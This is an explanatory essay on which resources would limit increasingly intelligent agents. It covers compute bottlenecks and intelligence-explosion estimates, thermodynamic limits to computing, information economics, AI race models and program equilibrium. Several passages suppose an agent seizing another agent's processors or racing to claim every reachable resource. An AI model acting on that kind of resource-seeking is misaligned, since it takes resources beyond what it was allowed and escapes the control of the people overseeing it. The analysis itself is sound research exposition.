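Suppose an analyst receives 600 reports a day, 30 of which matter, and has time to read 100. If she picks at random, she will find about five of the 30, or about ten with twice the time. Now suppose she learns to tell from a title whether a report matters, and that reading a title takes a twentieth as long as reading a report. Going through all 600 titles takes as long as reading 30 reports, so she can read the 30 that matter and still have time for another 40. Without this skill, she would need six times as much reading time to be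 sure of finding all 30. If she still can't answer her question, probably nobody has written the report she needs.

Similarly, Simon thought a new computer or department would save an organisation's attention only if it "listens and thinks more than it speaks".

Skill can also make the shortage worse. A better analyst might see that some reports make sense only when she compares them with others, and 600 reports can be paired in 179,700 ways. She would then have far more use for extra reading time than a novice who doesn't think to compare them.

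### What else could run short

Inputs other than processing capacity could be the scarcest, including fresh data, physical experiments, energy, time and other people's consent. The best-known account of how these might hold back a very intelligent system is *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

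Amodei borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, so once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots doesn't help much. He proposes that we similarly ask how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon. He calls this the marginal return to intelligence.

Time is one limit, because cells and animals grow at their own speed and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Suppose a project needs ten experiments in a row, each lasting a month, and human scientists need a month of thinking after each. The project would take them 20 months. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast would still need just over 10 months, and thinking even faster could save at most about three more days.

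Data can also be scarce. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better with the same data. Progress also depends on people's consent, since clinical trials have to follow the law and people change their habits slowly. Amodei adds that some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead, and that physics sets a minimum energy for some computations.

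Even so, Amodei thinks that biology's most important discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, could come at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented researchers. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. This suggests that ideas were scarcer than experiments. He also expects intelligence to make it possible to get around the other limits over time, for example by developing cell tests to replace animal tests, or by building a larger accelerator.

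A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that Amodei seems to imagine AIs only slightly smarter than the smartest people and gives no argument for why progress would stop there. In a footnote to his essay, Amodei says that AI will probably help to build better AI, but that this will matter less than one might expect because the returns to intelligence diminish. So the disagreement is about how quickly they diminish.

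### When thinking can replace experiments

We can make the disagreement more exact with a production function, a formula that gives the output from any combination of inputs. Let T be the amount of thinking that goes into some research and E the amount of experimenting, and let both start at 1. One possible formula is:

Output = 1 / (0.5/T + 0.5/E)

If E stays at 1 while T grows, the term 0.5/T shrinks towards zero and the output approaches 1/0.5, or 2. More thinking by the researchers can't raise it above 2.

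The formula above belongs to a family in which a single number, the elasticity of substitution, describes how easily one input replaces the other. If thinking becomes 10% cheaper relative to experiments, researchers who minimize their costs will use about 5% more thinking per experiment when the elasticity is 0.5, as it is in this formula, and about 20% more when it is 2. Economists call the inputs complements when the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. The table shows the output for three elasticities when E stays at 1.

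| Thinking (T) | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 31.6 | 266 |

In the first column, experiments soon become the binding constraint, or nearly so. When T is 100, doubling it raises the output from 1.98 to 1.99, whereas doubling the experiments would raise it to 3.92. In the other two columns, output has no upper limit as T grows.

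The same formulas show how an agent's needs might change as it becomes more skilful. Suppose it has a fixed budget, and a processor costs the same as an experiment. At the start, it should spend half its budget on processors and half on experiments, whatever the elasticity. Better software then lets the agent do four times as much thinking on each processor. If the elasticity is 0.5, the agent should cut processors to a third of its budget, because it now needs experiments more. If the elasticity is 2, it should raise them to 80%.

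Greater intelligence, in the sense of skill, can therefore make an agent want either more processing capacity or less. Premise 3, read as a claim about processing capacity, holds only if thinking can replace experiments fairly easily or experiments become plentiful for some other reason.

More thinking might have the same effect as running more experiments. If better design lets researchers learn ten times as much from each experiment, E is in effect 10, and the ceiling in the first column rises from 2 to 20. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) relies partly on this idea, arguing that researchers with almost unlimited thinking available would choose their experiments very carefully, reanalyse old data and use simulations where they could. It also points out that total progress doesn't depend on the slowest field, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even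 if medicine made no progress.

The paper estimates that about 1,000 times as much research effort would bring a century of technological progress in a decade, and raises the figure to 10,000 to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. It expects research effort by AI to grow at least ten million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, which seems more than enough. However, if the elasticity were 0.5 and the amount of experimenting stayed fixed, even ten million times as much thinking wouldn't quite double the output. The tenfold allowance is reasonable only if thinking can mostly replace experiments or multiply them.

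### Estimates from AI research

Economists have tried to measure these quantities for AI research, to learn whether AI systems could speed up the development of better ones. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes three views of what happens when a mind uses its abilities to improve itself. The process might fizzle out, continue at a steady exponential rate as the world economy has, or explode.

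On the fizzle view, each further improvement of the same size takes many times as much computing as the last. More processors would always help such an agent, but they might not be worth buying, even if nothing else would help. If each step took ten times as much computing as the one before, an agent that had reached 1,000 units after three steps would need another 9,000 to take the fourth.

In AI research, it is also hard to separate thinking from experimenting, because both run on processors. A biologist needs cells or animals for an experiment, but an AI researcher mostly needs processors, because the usual experiment is to train a model and measure how well it does. When economists ask whether compute will be a bottleneck, they often mean compute for experiments. A shortage of this compute is a shortage of processing capacity, but it holds researchers back by depriving them of the observations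 that the experiments would produce.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between research compute and human labour at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, so they could see how far the companies had shifted from labour to compute.

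Their two measures of the research input gave very different elasticities. Using the amount of computing, they estimated 2.58, which makes computing and labour good substitutes. Using the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, they estimated −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra thinking would add nothing without extra experiments.

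The answers differ because the largest models grew so fast. If the price of computing falls to a tenth while the newest model needs a hundred times as much of it, a full-scale experiment costs ten times as much as before. Companies that kept paying for such experiments must have found them hard to replace.

Whitfill and Wu don't say which answer is right. They relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they assumed the same ratio for every company and year. Because this assumption in effect fixes the number of full-scale experiments, they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

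The ratio of research to training computing is in doubt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI devoted 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. That ratio is nine to one, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed one to three. The two sources may draw the line between research and training differently, but a 27-fold gap makes the ratio a poor basis for estimating an elasticity.

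In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on computing mixed. They report estimates suggesting that the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half if AI took over all AI research and nothing else got in the way. But if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion.

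Much then depends on how well researchers can predict the behaviour of a large model from a small one. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is good enough, the same processors can run a thousand tests instead of one. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a single improvement in these predictions raises the ceiling but doesn't remove it. Researchers would have to keep improving their predictions to escape it.

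Chan and colleagues also point out that a large training run can take three months or more. A researcher who thinks faster doesn't shorten it, though more efficient training might. It may also be possible to keep improving the same model after its main training run.

Cunningham and colleagues show how AI could speed up research for a while and then stop doing so. Suppose training a model involves two procedures that each take an hour, and AI can improve only one of them. However fast that procedure becomes, training will still take more than an hour. Once it takes almost no time, training can't get much faster until the other procedure improves.

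Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would begin to accelerate by itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests, raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents came into use is 9%, and they think it has been rising. These figures don't show which input is holding research back. To find out, we would need to know how AI companies divide their spending among staff, experiments and AI systems that do research, but Cunningham and colleagues found no data on spending on those AI systems. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) doesn't answer the question either, because it models only whether AI thinking can replace human thinking and leaves compute for experiments to later work.

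### What limits developers now

AI developers are short of several things at once. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. But the computing used in the largest training runs had been growing about 4.5-fold a year, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. If both rates continued, the largest run's share of the world's chips would double about every two years, which could not go on for long.

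Electricity is a related limit. OpenAI was using H100 chips in 2024, which draw up to 700 watts each. A million of them would draw up to 700 megawatts before cooling, not far short of the output of a large nuclear reactor. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in March 2025 that the largest training runs could grow about 10,000-fold before power and other limits stopped them. If training runs grew 4.5-fold a year, that would take about six years.

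Processors can sit idle while they wait for data from memory. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but it can read only about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its main memory, so it has to do nearly 300 operations per byte to stay busy. A language model writing a reply for one user does only about one operation per byte, because it has to read all its stored numbers again for each new word or part of a word. Developers get around this by answering many users together, so that the chip can use each number many times each time it reads it. Newer chips have faster memory, but their processors are also faster and need more data.

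A shortage of training data is a shortage of information rather than processing capacity. Chan and colleagues report that the amount of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers can use processing capacity to produce more training data, by having a model attempt problems, checking its answers by computer, and training it on the attempts that succeed. In biology, checking an answer may take a laboratory and several months.

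None of this shows what would limit a far more capable system. Chips and electricity are scarce partly because demand has grown faster than people can build factories and power stations. Better software can also get more from the same chips and electricity. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell about 700-fold in seven years. A system better at research might find another reduction like that, and then run short of something else.

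Developers' needs also differ from an agent's. A company wants processors to serve its customers and train its next model, while an agent that runs on those processors might need only one file. Yudkowsky adds that an intelligent system, unlike a pile of uranium, will look for ways around whatever is slowing it down. It could overcome a shortage of factories this way, but not a limit set by the laws of physics.

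### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961, Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit:

Minimum energy = k × temperature × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of deep space, it is a hundred times less.

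The reason is entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements a system might be in. Before the computer erases a bit, the bit could be 0 or 1. Afterwards it can only be 0, so the memory has half as many possible arrangements. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the memory loses, which they do by absorbing heat.

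Today's computers are nowhere near this limit. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, about 250 million times the minimum for one bit at room temperature. Each operation handles many bits, so the true gap is smaller but still very large.

Cooling a computer saves energy on erasing bits only if its surroundings are cold too. In a refrigerator at 3 kelvin, it would give off a hundredth as much heat for each bit it erased, but the refrigerator would have to pump that heat into a room at 300 kelvin. Even a perfect refrigerator would use enough energy to bring the total back to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

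Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, which computing doesn't always require. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If it outputs 0 and discards the inputs, it has erased information, because the inputs could have been any of three pairs. Keeping the inputs avoids this, but the memory fills up with intermediate results. In 1973, the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer can copy its answer and then run the calculation backwards, which returns its memory to its original state without erasing anything. In principle, such a computer can use arbitrarily little energy per step if it runs slowly enough. In practice, any computer makes errors, and it has to erase the record of each error it corrects.

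Speed and storage have limits as well. In *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated them for a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre. Its energy limits its speed, because a system needs a minimum amount of energy to change from one distinguishable state to another within a given time. If the computer could use all the energy in its mass, it could perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Its entropy limits its memory to about 10³¹ bits. These figures are upper bounds rather than a practical design, since the computer would be hotter than 500 million degrees.

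In such a computer, each bit could change billions of times before a signal travelling at the speed of light crossed the machine, so its parts would have to do most of their work separately. For very fast computers, transmission may be a tighter limit than computing or storage. Making the computer bigger gives it more memory, but signals then take longer to cross it. Light would need about 43 milliseconds to cross a computer as wide as the Earth.

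### Waiting for a colder universe

The universe is cooling as it expands, so a civilisation that cared about how much computing it could do in total, and not about how soon, might have a reason to wait. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed this in *That Is Not Dead Which Can Eternal Lie* (2017) to explain why we see no aliens. They called it the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers.

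One joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits at 300 kelvin, and a hundred times as many at 3 kelvin. In the distant future, the background temperature should level off near 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, and Sandberg and colleagues calculated that a civilisation could then do about 10³⁰ times as much computing with the same energy. It would have to stay dormant for more than a trillion years, protect its stores from rivals and keep the same goals throughout.

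In a 2019 comment, Bennett, the economist Robin Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel replied that civilisations don't need to wait. The original calculation assumes that a computer can get rid of entropy only by sending it into the background radiation that fills space. But the universe today contains many systems that are far from their maximum entropy, and a computer can transfer entropy to those instead. It can erase one bit for each bit of entropy that such a system can still absorb, whatever the temperature.

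A box of gas shows why the temperature cancels out. Suppose a single molecule is in the left half of a box. If it pushes a piston as it expands into the whole box, it takes heat from its surroundings and does work equal to k × temperature × ln 2, which is exactly enough to erase one bit. At 3 kelvin, erasing a bit takes a hundredth of the energy it takes at 300 kelvin, but the molecule also does only a hundredth of the work. It can therefore erase one bit at either temperature, and a civilisation would gain nothing by waiting a trillion years to use it at a lower one.

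A charged battery is different because it still holds the same energy when its surroundings are colder. If the heat could go only into the background radiation, it would be better to save the battery. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel accept that this may be the case in the distant future. But a civilisation could save its batteries and compute now using other systems, so the argument gives it no reason to sleep.

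### Information, energy or room for entropy

For an agent that wants to compute as much as possible, the scarce resource at the limit is room for entropy to increase, which is the difference between how disordered things are now and how disordered they could be. Computing uses up this room but doesn't destroy energy, since a computer that uses a joule of electricity gives off a joule of heat. Blank memory provides such room, and so does a molecule confined to half of its box.

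This differs from the information used to make decisions, even though an agent can get work from the molecule only if it knows which half the molecule is in. One bit of such knowledge is worth 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, which has little to do with what information is worth for making decisions. At the same rate, the 0.88 bits in the flood forecast would be worth about 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ joules, yet the forecast saved the town 1.4 million on average. An agent could also have unlimited room for entropy and still not know whether the river would rise.

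Most goals would never bring an agent near these limits. The agent counting sand on Boracay would finish long before it ran out of room for entropy, and an agent that needed results quickly might care much more about the speed of light. But an agent that wanted as many digits of pi as possible would never finish, so it would have a reason to use every cold gas cloud and blank memory it could reach. It would also have a reason to reach them before any other agent did, because once a gas has expanded, nobody can use it again.

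## Whether agents that need information cooperate or compete

Two agents can't both use up the same cold gas cloud, but both can use the same map of where the clouds are. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) illustrates the difference with a company that spends 10,000 engineering hours designing a disk drive. A factory with 100 workers can then make 100,000 drives a year. To make twice as many, the company needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but both factories can use the same design.

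A person's skill is harder to share than information. Romer observes that someone who can add can be in only one place at a time, and that teaching a second person to add costs as much as teaching the first. An AI agent's skills are easier to share than a person's because its owner can copy the file that contains them for almost nothing, but each running copy takes up processor time.

Agents lose comparatively little by exchanging facts. Those that worked together in July 2026 lost very little by posting their findings for others to read.

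Agents can't share processing capacity in this way, though they can trade it. Suppose two agents each own 100 processor-hours a day. One needs 150 on Monday and 50 on Tuesday, and the other needs 50 on Monday and 150 on Tuesday. If each lends the other 50 hours, both get everything they need. But if both need 150 hours on both days, 100 hours of work will go undone each day however they divide the 200 they have. Each then has a reason to seize the other's processors if it would gain more than it lost. It would have much less reason to seize the other's facts, because a copy would be just as useful.

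This gives some support to the fourth premise, that whether agents cooperate or compete depends on what is scarce. The premise implies that agents would swap scarce facts but fight over scarce computing capacity. Yet people trade processor-hours every day without fighting, and often find facts much harder to trade.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explains why information is hard to sell. A buyer doesn't know what a piece of information is worth until she has it, and by then she no longer needs to pay for it. She can also copy and resell it, which destroys the seller's monopoly. Patents and similar laws help only in part, because using information tends to reveal it, and employees take what they know to new jobs.

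Suppose a survey costs 15 to make and is worth 10 to each of three landowners. Its total value is 30, so it is worth making. But if the first buyer passes it on to the other two, the surveyor earns 10, loses 5 and won't make another. If she can prevent copying, she may set a price that some people can't afford, even though letting them read the survey would cost nothing. Arrow therefore thinks private markets will tend to produce too little information and underuse what they produce.

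### When a fact is worth more if others don't know it

Hibbard expected agents with conflicting goals to keep secrets from one another, and Hirshleifer shows in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) how this can happen even among peaceful traders.

In his example, everyone has 100 units of corn now. Next year will bring one of two states of the world, which we can call good and bad weather. Each person will harvest 200 units if the weather is good, which has a 60% chance, and 80 if it is bad. People trade claims to next year's corn. A claim to one unit if the weather is good costs 0.3 units of present corn, and a claim to one unit if it is bad costs 0.5.

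One trader secretly learns that the weather will be good. She sells her claims to the bad-weather harvest, which she knows are worthless, for 40 units. She spends the 40 on claims to another 133 units of good-weather corn, so she will have 333 next year instead of 200. Her information doesn't increase the harvest, so the other traders together end up with 133 units less.

If everyone had learned the news at the same moment, nobody would have bought the bad-weather claims. Prices would have changed, but everyone would have kept their own 200 units. The news would have been worth nothing to the community, though each member would have paid to hear it before the others. Agents can therefore spend a lot competing for information that leaves the group no better off.

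The trader might not keep her secret for long. Once she has bought good-weather claims, she gains if others find out, because the price then rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Hirshleifer points out that Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years failing to enforce the patent, could have speculated on cotton prices and cotton land instead. He was the first to know that both were likely to change.

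Public news can also do harm. Suppose one farmer harvests 100 sacks in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, while another harvests 100 sacks in a dry year and nothing in a wet one. Wet and dry years are equally likely. Each farmer's satisfaction is the square root of the number of sacks, so the first few sacks matter much more than the last few.

If they agree beforehand to share whatever grows, each is certain to get 50 sacks, which gives a satisfaction of √50, or about 7.07. If they don't share, each has an equal chance of a satisfaction of √100, or 10, and a satisfaction of 0, for an average of 5.

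Now suppose a forecaster announces next year's weather before they make their agreement. The farmer with the right field knows he will have 100 sacks and has no reason to give any away. Without a deal, each farmer's expected utility before the announcement is only 5. Each would therefore give up as many as 25 of his 50 sacks to delay the announcement until they had signed, since keeping 25 would also give him a utility of √25 = 5.

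Hirshleifer reached the same conclusion about markets in which people dislike risk. They would pay to prevent the release of information before they had traded. He added that this might not hold if people could use the information to produce more. If the forecast came before the farmers agreed to share, it would have to double the successful harvest to 200 sacks to leave them as well off as sharing without a forecast. But if they had already agreed to share, any increase would help them both.

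Good's theorem still holds, because it concerns an agent whose options stay the same when it learns something. Here, learning can remove an option, because a sharing agreement is available only while the other farmer is willing to sign it.

An agent can also lose by being the only one to learn something. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes a game by the economist Martin Osborne, retold here with a shipowner and a captain. If the owner lends the captain her ship and he trades honestly, each earns 2. If he instead steals the cargo and flees north or south, she gets nothing. He gets nothing either if he takes the route that a patrol is watching, but he gets 3 if he takes the other.

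If the captain doesn't know where the patrol is, fleeing earns him 1.5 on average and trading honestly earns him 2, so he trades honestly and the owner lends him the ship. If he finds out, and she knows that he has, she can predict that he will flee, so she keeps the ship in harbour and earns 1. His payoff falls to at most 1.5. He would do better to refuse the information, provided she could see that he had refused it.

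### A race to build the first AI

In a race, the same problem can affect people outside it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams that are each trying to build the first very powerful AI. The model has four parts:

- **Capability.** Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and some maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners.
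- **Safety.** Each team chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.
- **Disaster.** If the winner's safety level is s, its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- **Enmity.** A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between them. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

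Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. They do this for three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

Suppose two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's. If one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so its expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases disaster is now more likely by ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(2e). If μ is 2 and e is 1, both teams choose complete safety.

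A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks the weaker it is. With the same μ and e, its safety level is half its capability. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals the gap in capability, up to a maximum of 1. The table gives the chance of disaster in three possible races and the average over all races.

| Capabilities of the two teams | They know neither | Each knows its own | They know both |
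|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 1.5 | 0% | 20% | 90% |
| 1.6 and 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | 0% | 80% | 90% |
| Average over all races | 0% | 33% | 42% |

To see where the 90% comes from, suppose the team with 1.6 chose a safety level of 0.5, giving it a score of 1.1. The team with 1.5 could overtake it with a safety level just below 0.4 and would then have almost a 40% chance of a successful AI, which is better than losing. To be secure, the leader therefore has to lower its own safety level to 0.1. Its score is then 1.5, which its rival could match only by giving up all precautions.

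A race therefore becomes more dangerous when a team learns that its rival is close, and safer when it learns that the rival is far behind. With μ at 2 and e at 1, this knowledge increases the danger on average. But if μ is 1 and e is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when each also knows the other's. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it private otherwise. They add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements.

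More teams usually raise the chance of disaster. With five teams instead of two, and with μ back at 2 and e back at 1, the average chance rises to 60% if nobody knows anything and to about 67% in both the other cases.

The safest case in this model is also the hardest to bring about, because teams must not know even their own capabilities. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this, since people knew what resources they had but not how hard it would be to build an AI. Teams learn more about that difficulty as they make progress, and they can't easily forget what they learn.

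### How much a small lead matters

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this rule with one that leaves room for luck. In their model, two states race to build a dangerous military technology:

Chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

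The lead is the difference between the two states' scores, and m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning whatever either does. With a lead of 0.1, a state has a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 99% if m is 50.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. When luck matters more than a small lead, cutting corners gains a state very little, so even states that know they are evenly matched take few risks. Making capabilities public then lowers the overall risk, because revealing large gaps reduces risk more than revealing small ones increases it. In the high-enmity case they plot, public knowledge lowers the risk when decisiveness (m) is below about 6 and raises it above that. As in the earlier model, a race is never more dangerous when states don't know even their own capabilities than when each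 knows only its own.

The result also depends on who can cause a disaster. If a losing state can still cause one, for example by testing an unsafe version of the technology, the race becomes more dangerous whatever the states know. Each state then bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with historical races. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, perhaps hoping the United States would give up. He offered no proof. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States sped up its own programme. By 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and knew the Soviet Union had only four. In the space race, by contrast, the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik openly. The United States then knew it was close behind, gave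 priority to a neglected project, and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without starting a race with its rivals.

These cases fit the model, but they are few, and each has other possible explanations. The missile race doesn't fit it especially well after 1961. By then the United States knew how far ahead it was, yet it had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including their own. They also note that leading AI companies regularly publish their results and still invest in safety, which the earlier model would not have predicted.

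Both models treat a disaster as no worse than the worst way of losing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows it to be much worse, and lets each of two states choose between racing to build superintelligence and pausing. If the states are almost level and confident that they can build it, they tend to race. If losing control of it would be bad enough, both do best to pause. In a range between these extremes, each state would pause if it could trust the other to do the same. There, learning what a rival is doing could stop a race, but learning how capable it is might not.

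Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and their conclusions depend on how much harm governments think the catastrophe would do. Their paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

### What people do when they fall behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They paired up participants online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company developing a technology. In every round, they chose either safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it forward one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance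 of being the last.

Unsafe development also paid more in each round. Each participant earned 1 if both chose safe and 2 if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe one earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, or the two split it if they tied. But each unsafe choice added to the risk that a participant who won or tied would lose everything. For someone who always chose unsafe, that risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

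The rules strongly reward a small lead. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90%. If both participants always choose safe, each earns 9 plus half the prize, for a total of 59. If one of them chooses unsafe just once, she finishes half a step ahead and has 110.4, with a 10% risk of losing it. Her expected total is about 99.

Fernández Domingos and Han announced two predictions before the experiment, and the results supported neither. Participants were no more cautious when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and those who disliked risk in a separate test were no more likely to choose the safe option.

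The result in the title comes from later, exploratory analysis. When both participants had just chosen safe, the one who was behind was more likely to choose unsafe next. The effect barely reached statistical significance, and only in a version of the analysis that included each participant's first choice. Among participants who had just chosen unsafe against a safe rival, it was those ahead who were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose unsafe again.

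The rival's last move was a better predictor. When two participants were level and one had just chosen safe, her odds of choosing unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if her rival had just chosen unsafe rather than safe. This suggests that people will copy a rival's recklessness when they can see it. They may also copy a rival's caution, so whether making conduct visible helps may depend on how the rivals begin.

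The experiment can't show whether secrecy would have made the race safer, because all participants could see their rival's moves, progress and risk. A setback also harmed only the participant who took the risk, whereas in the race models a disaster harms everyone.

### Private information and war

Researchers who study war often see private information as a danger. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states would ever fight when both sides could avoid the losses of war by agreeing on a settlement beforehand.

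Suppose North and South both claim a province worth 100. Each would lose 10 by fighting a war, and North would have a 60% chance of winning. War is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to North and 40 − 10 = 30 to South. Any settlement that gives North between 50 and 70 and South the rest is at least as good for both as fighting.

But suppose South thinks North has only a 30% chance. It then expects 70 − 10 = 60 from a war, so it will offer North at most 40. North won't accept less than 50, so they fight. If South knew North's real strength, they could settle.

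North can't solve the problem just by telling South that it is strong, because it would say so even if it were weak. It could prove its strength by showing South its army, but this might help South prepare for an attack. Fearon therefore argues that one cause of war is private information about capabilities and resolve, combined with an incentive to misrepresent it.

His other cause can lead to war even if both sides know everything. Suppose North and South both know that South will be much stronger next year. South could promise not to use its new strength to demand more of the province, but North cannot make it keep the promise, so North may prefer to fight now. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that both causes could lead a state to attack a rival that was about to build superintelligence, and that unenforceable promises are the more serious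 problem.

Another objection is that states nearly always have private information but seldom go to war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that the conditions Fearon describes are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular dispute ended in war is like explaining why a coin landed heads.

Knowing a rival's strength can therefore help prevent a war and yet make a technology race more dangerous, mainly because the prize can be divided in one case and not in the other. North and South can divide the province in proportion to their strength, so if they learn that they are equally strong, they can split it evenly. Two teams in a decisive race cannot split the prize, and if they learn that they are equally strong, each can win everything by taking slightly fewer precautions than the other.

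The teams could make their race more like the dispute over the province by agreeing to share the benefits of a successful AI, whoever built it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this would lower their enmity, and with no enmity neither team would gain by skimping on safety. Like the farmers, they would find it easiest to agree before they knew who would win.

### Programs that read each other's code

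Computer programs could solve the problem of unenforceable promises in a way states can't, by letting each other read their code. The usual test is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and earn 1.

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied what happens if each player submits a program that can read the other's code before it chooses. One program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each earns 3. A player who submits anything else faces a program that defects, and earns at most 1.

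This solution is fragile. If one programmer adds a blank line, the texts no longer match and both programs defect. In 2014, researchers including Patrick LaVictoire and Eliezer Yudkowsky described a more flexible program called FairBot. It searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one.

Two FairBots will cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof that the other will cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result from mathematical logic. It states that if a system can prove "if this claim has a proof, then it is true", then it can also prove the claim. Here the claim is that both FairBots cooperate. If this has a proof, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes the claim true. The system can prove this from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds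 that proof and cooperates. A FairBot also won't cooperate with a program that defects against it, as long as its proof system never proves anything false.

Establishing trust by searching for proofs can take a great deal of computing. In 2019, the researcher Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that needs less. It cooperates outright with a small probability, such as 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's choice. When two of these programs play each other, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright, which takes about 20 steps on average if the probability is 5%. Every earlier program in the chain then cooperates too.

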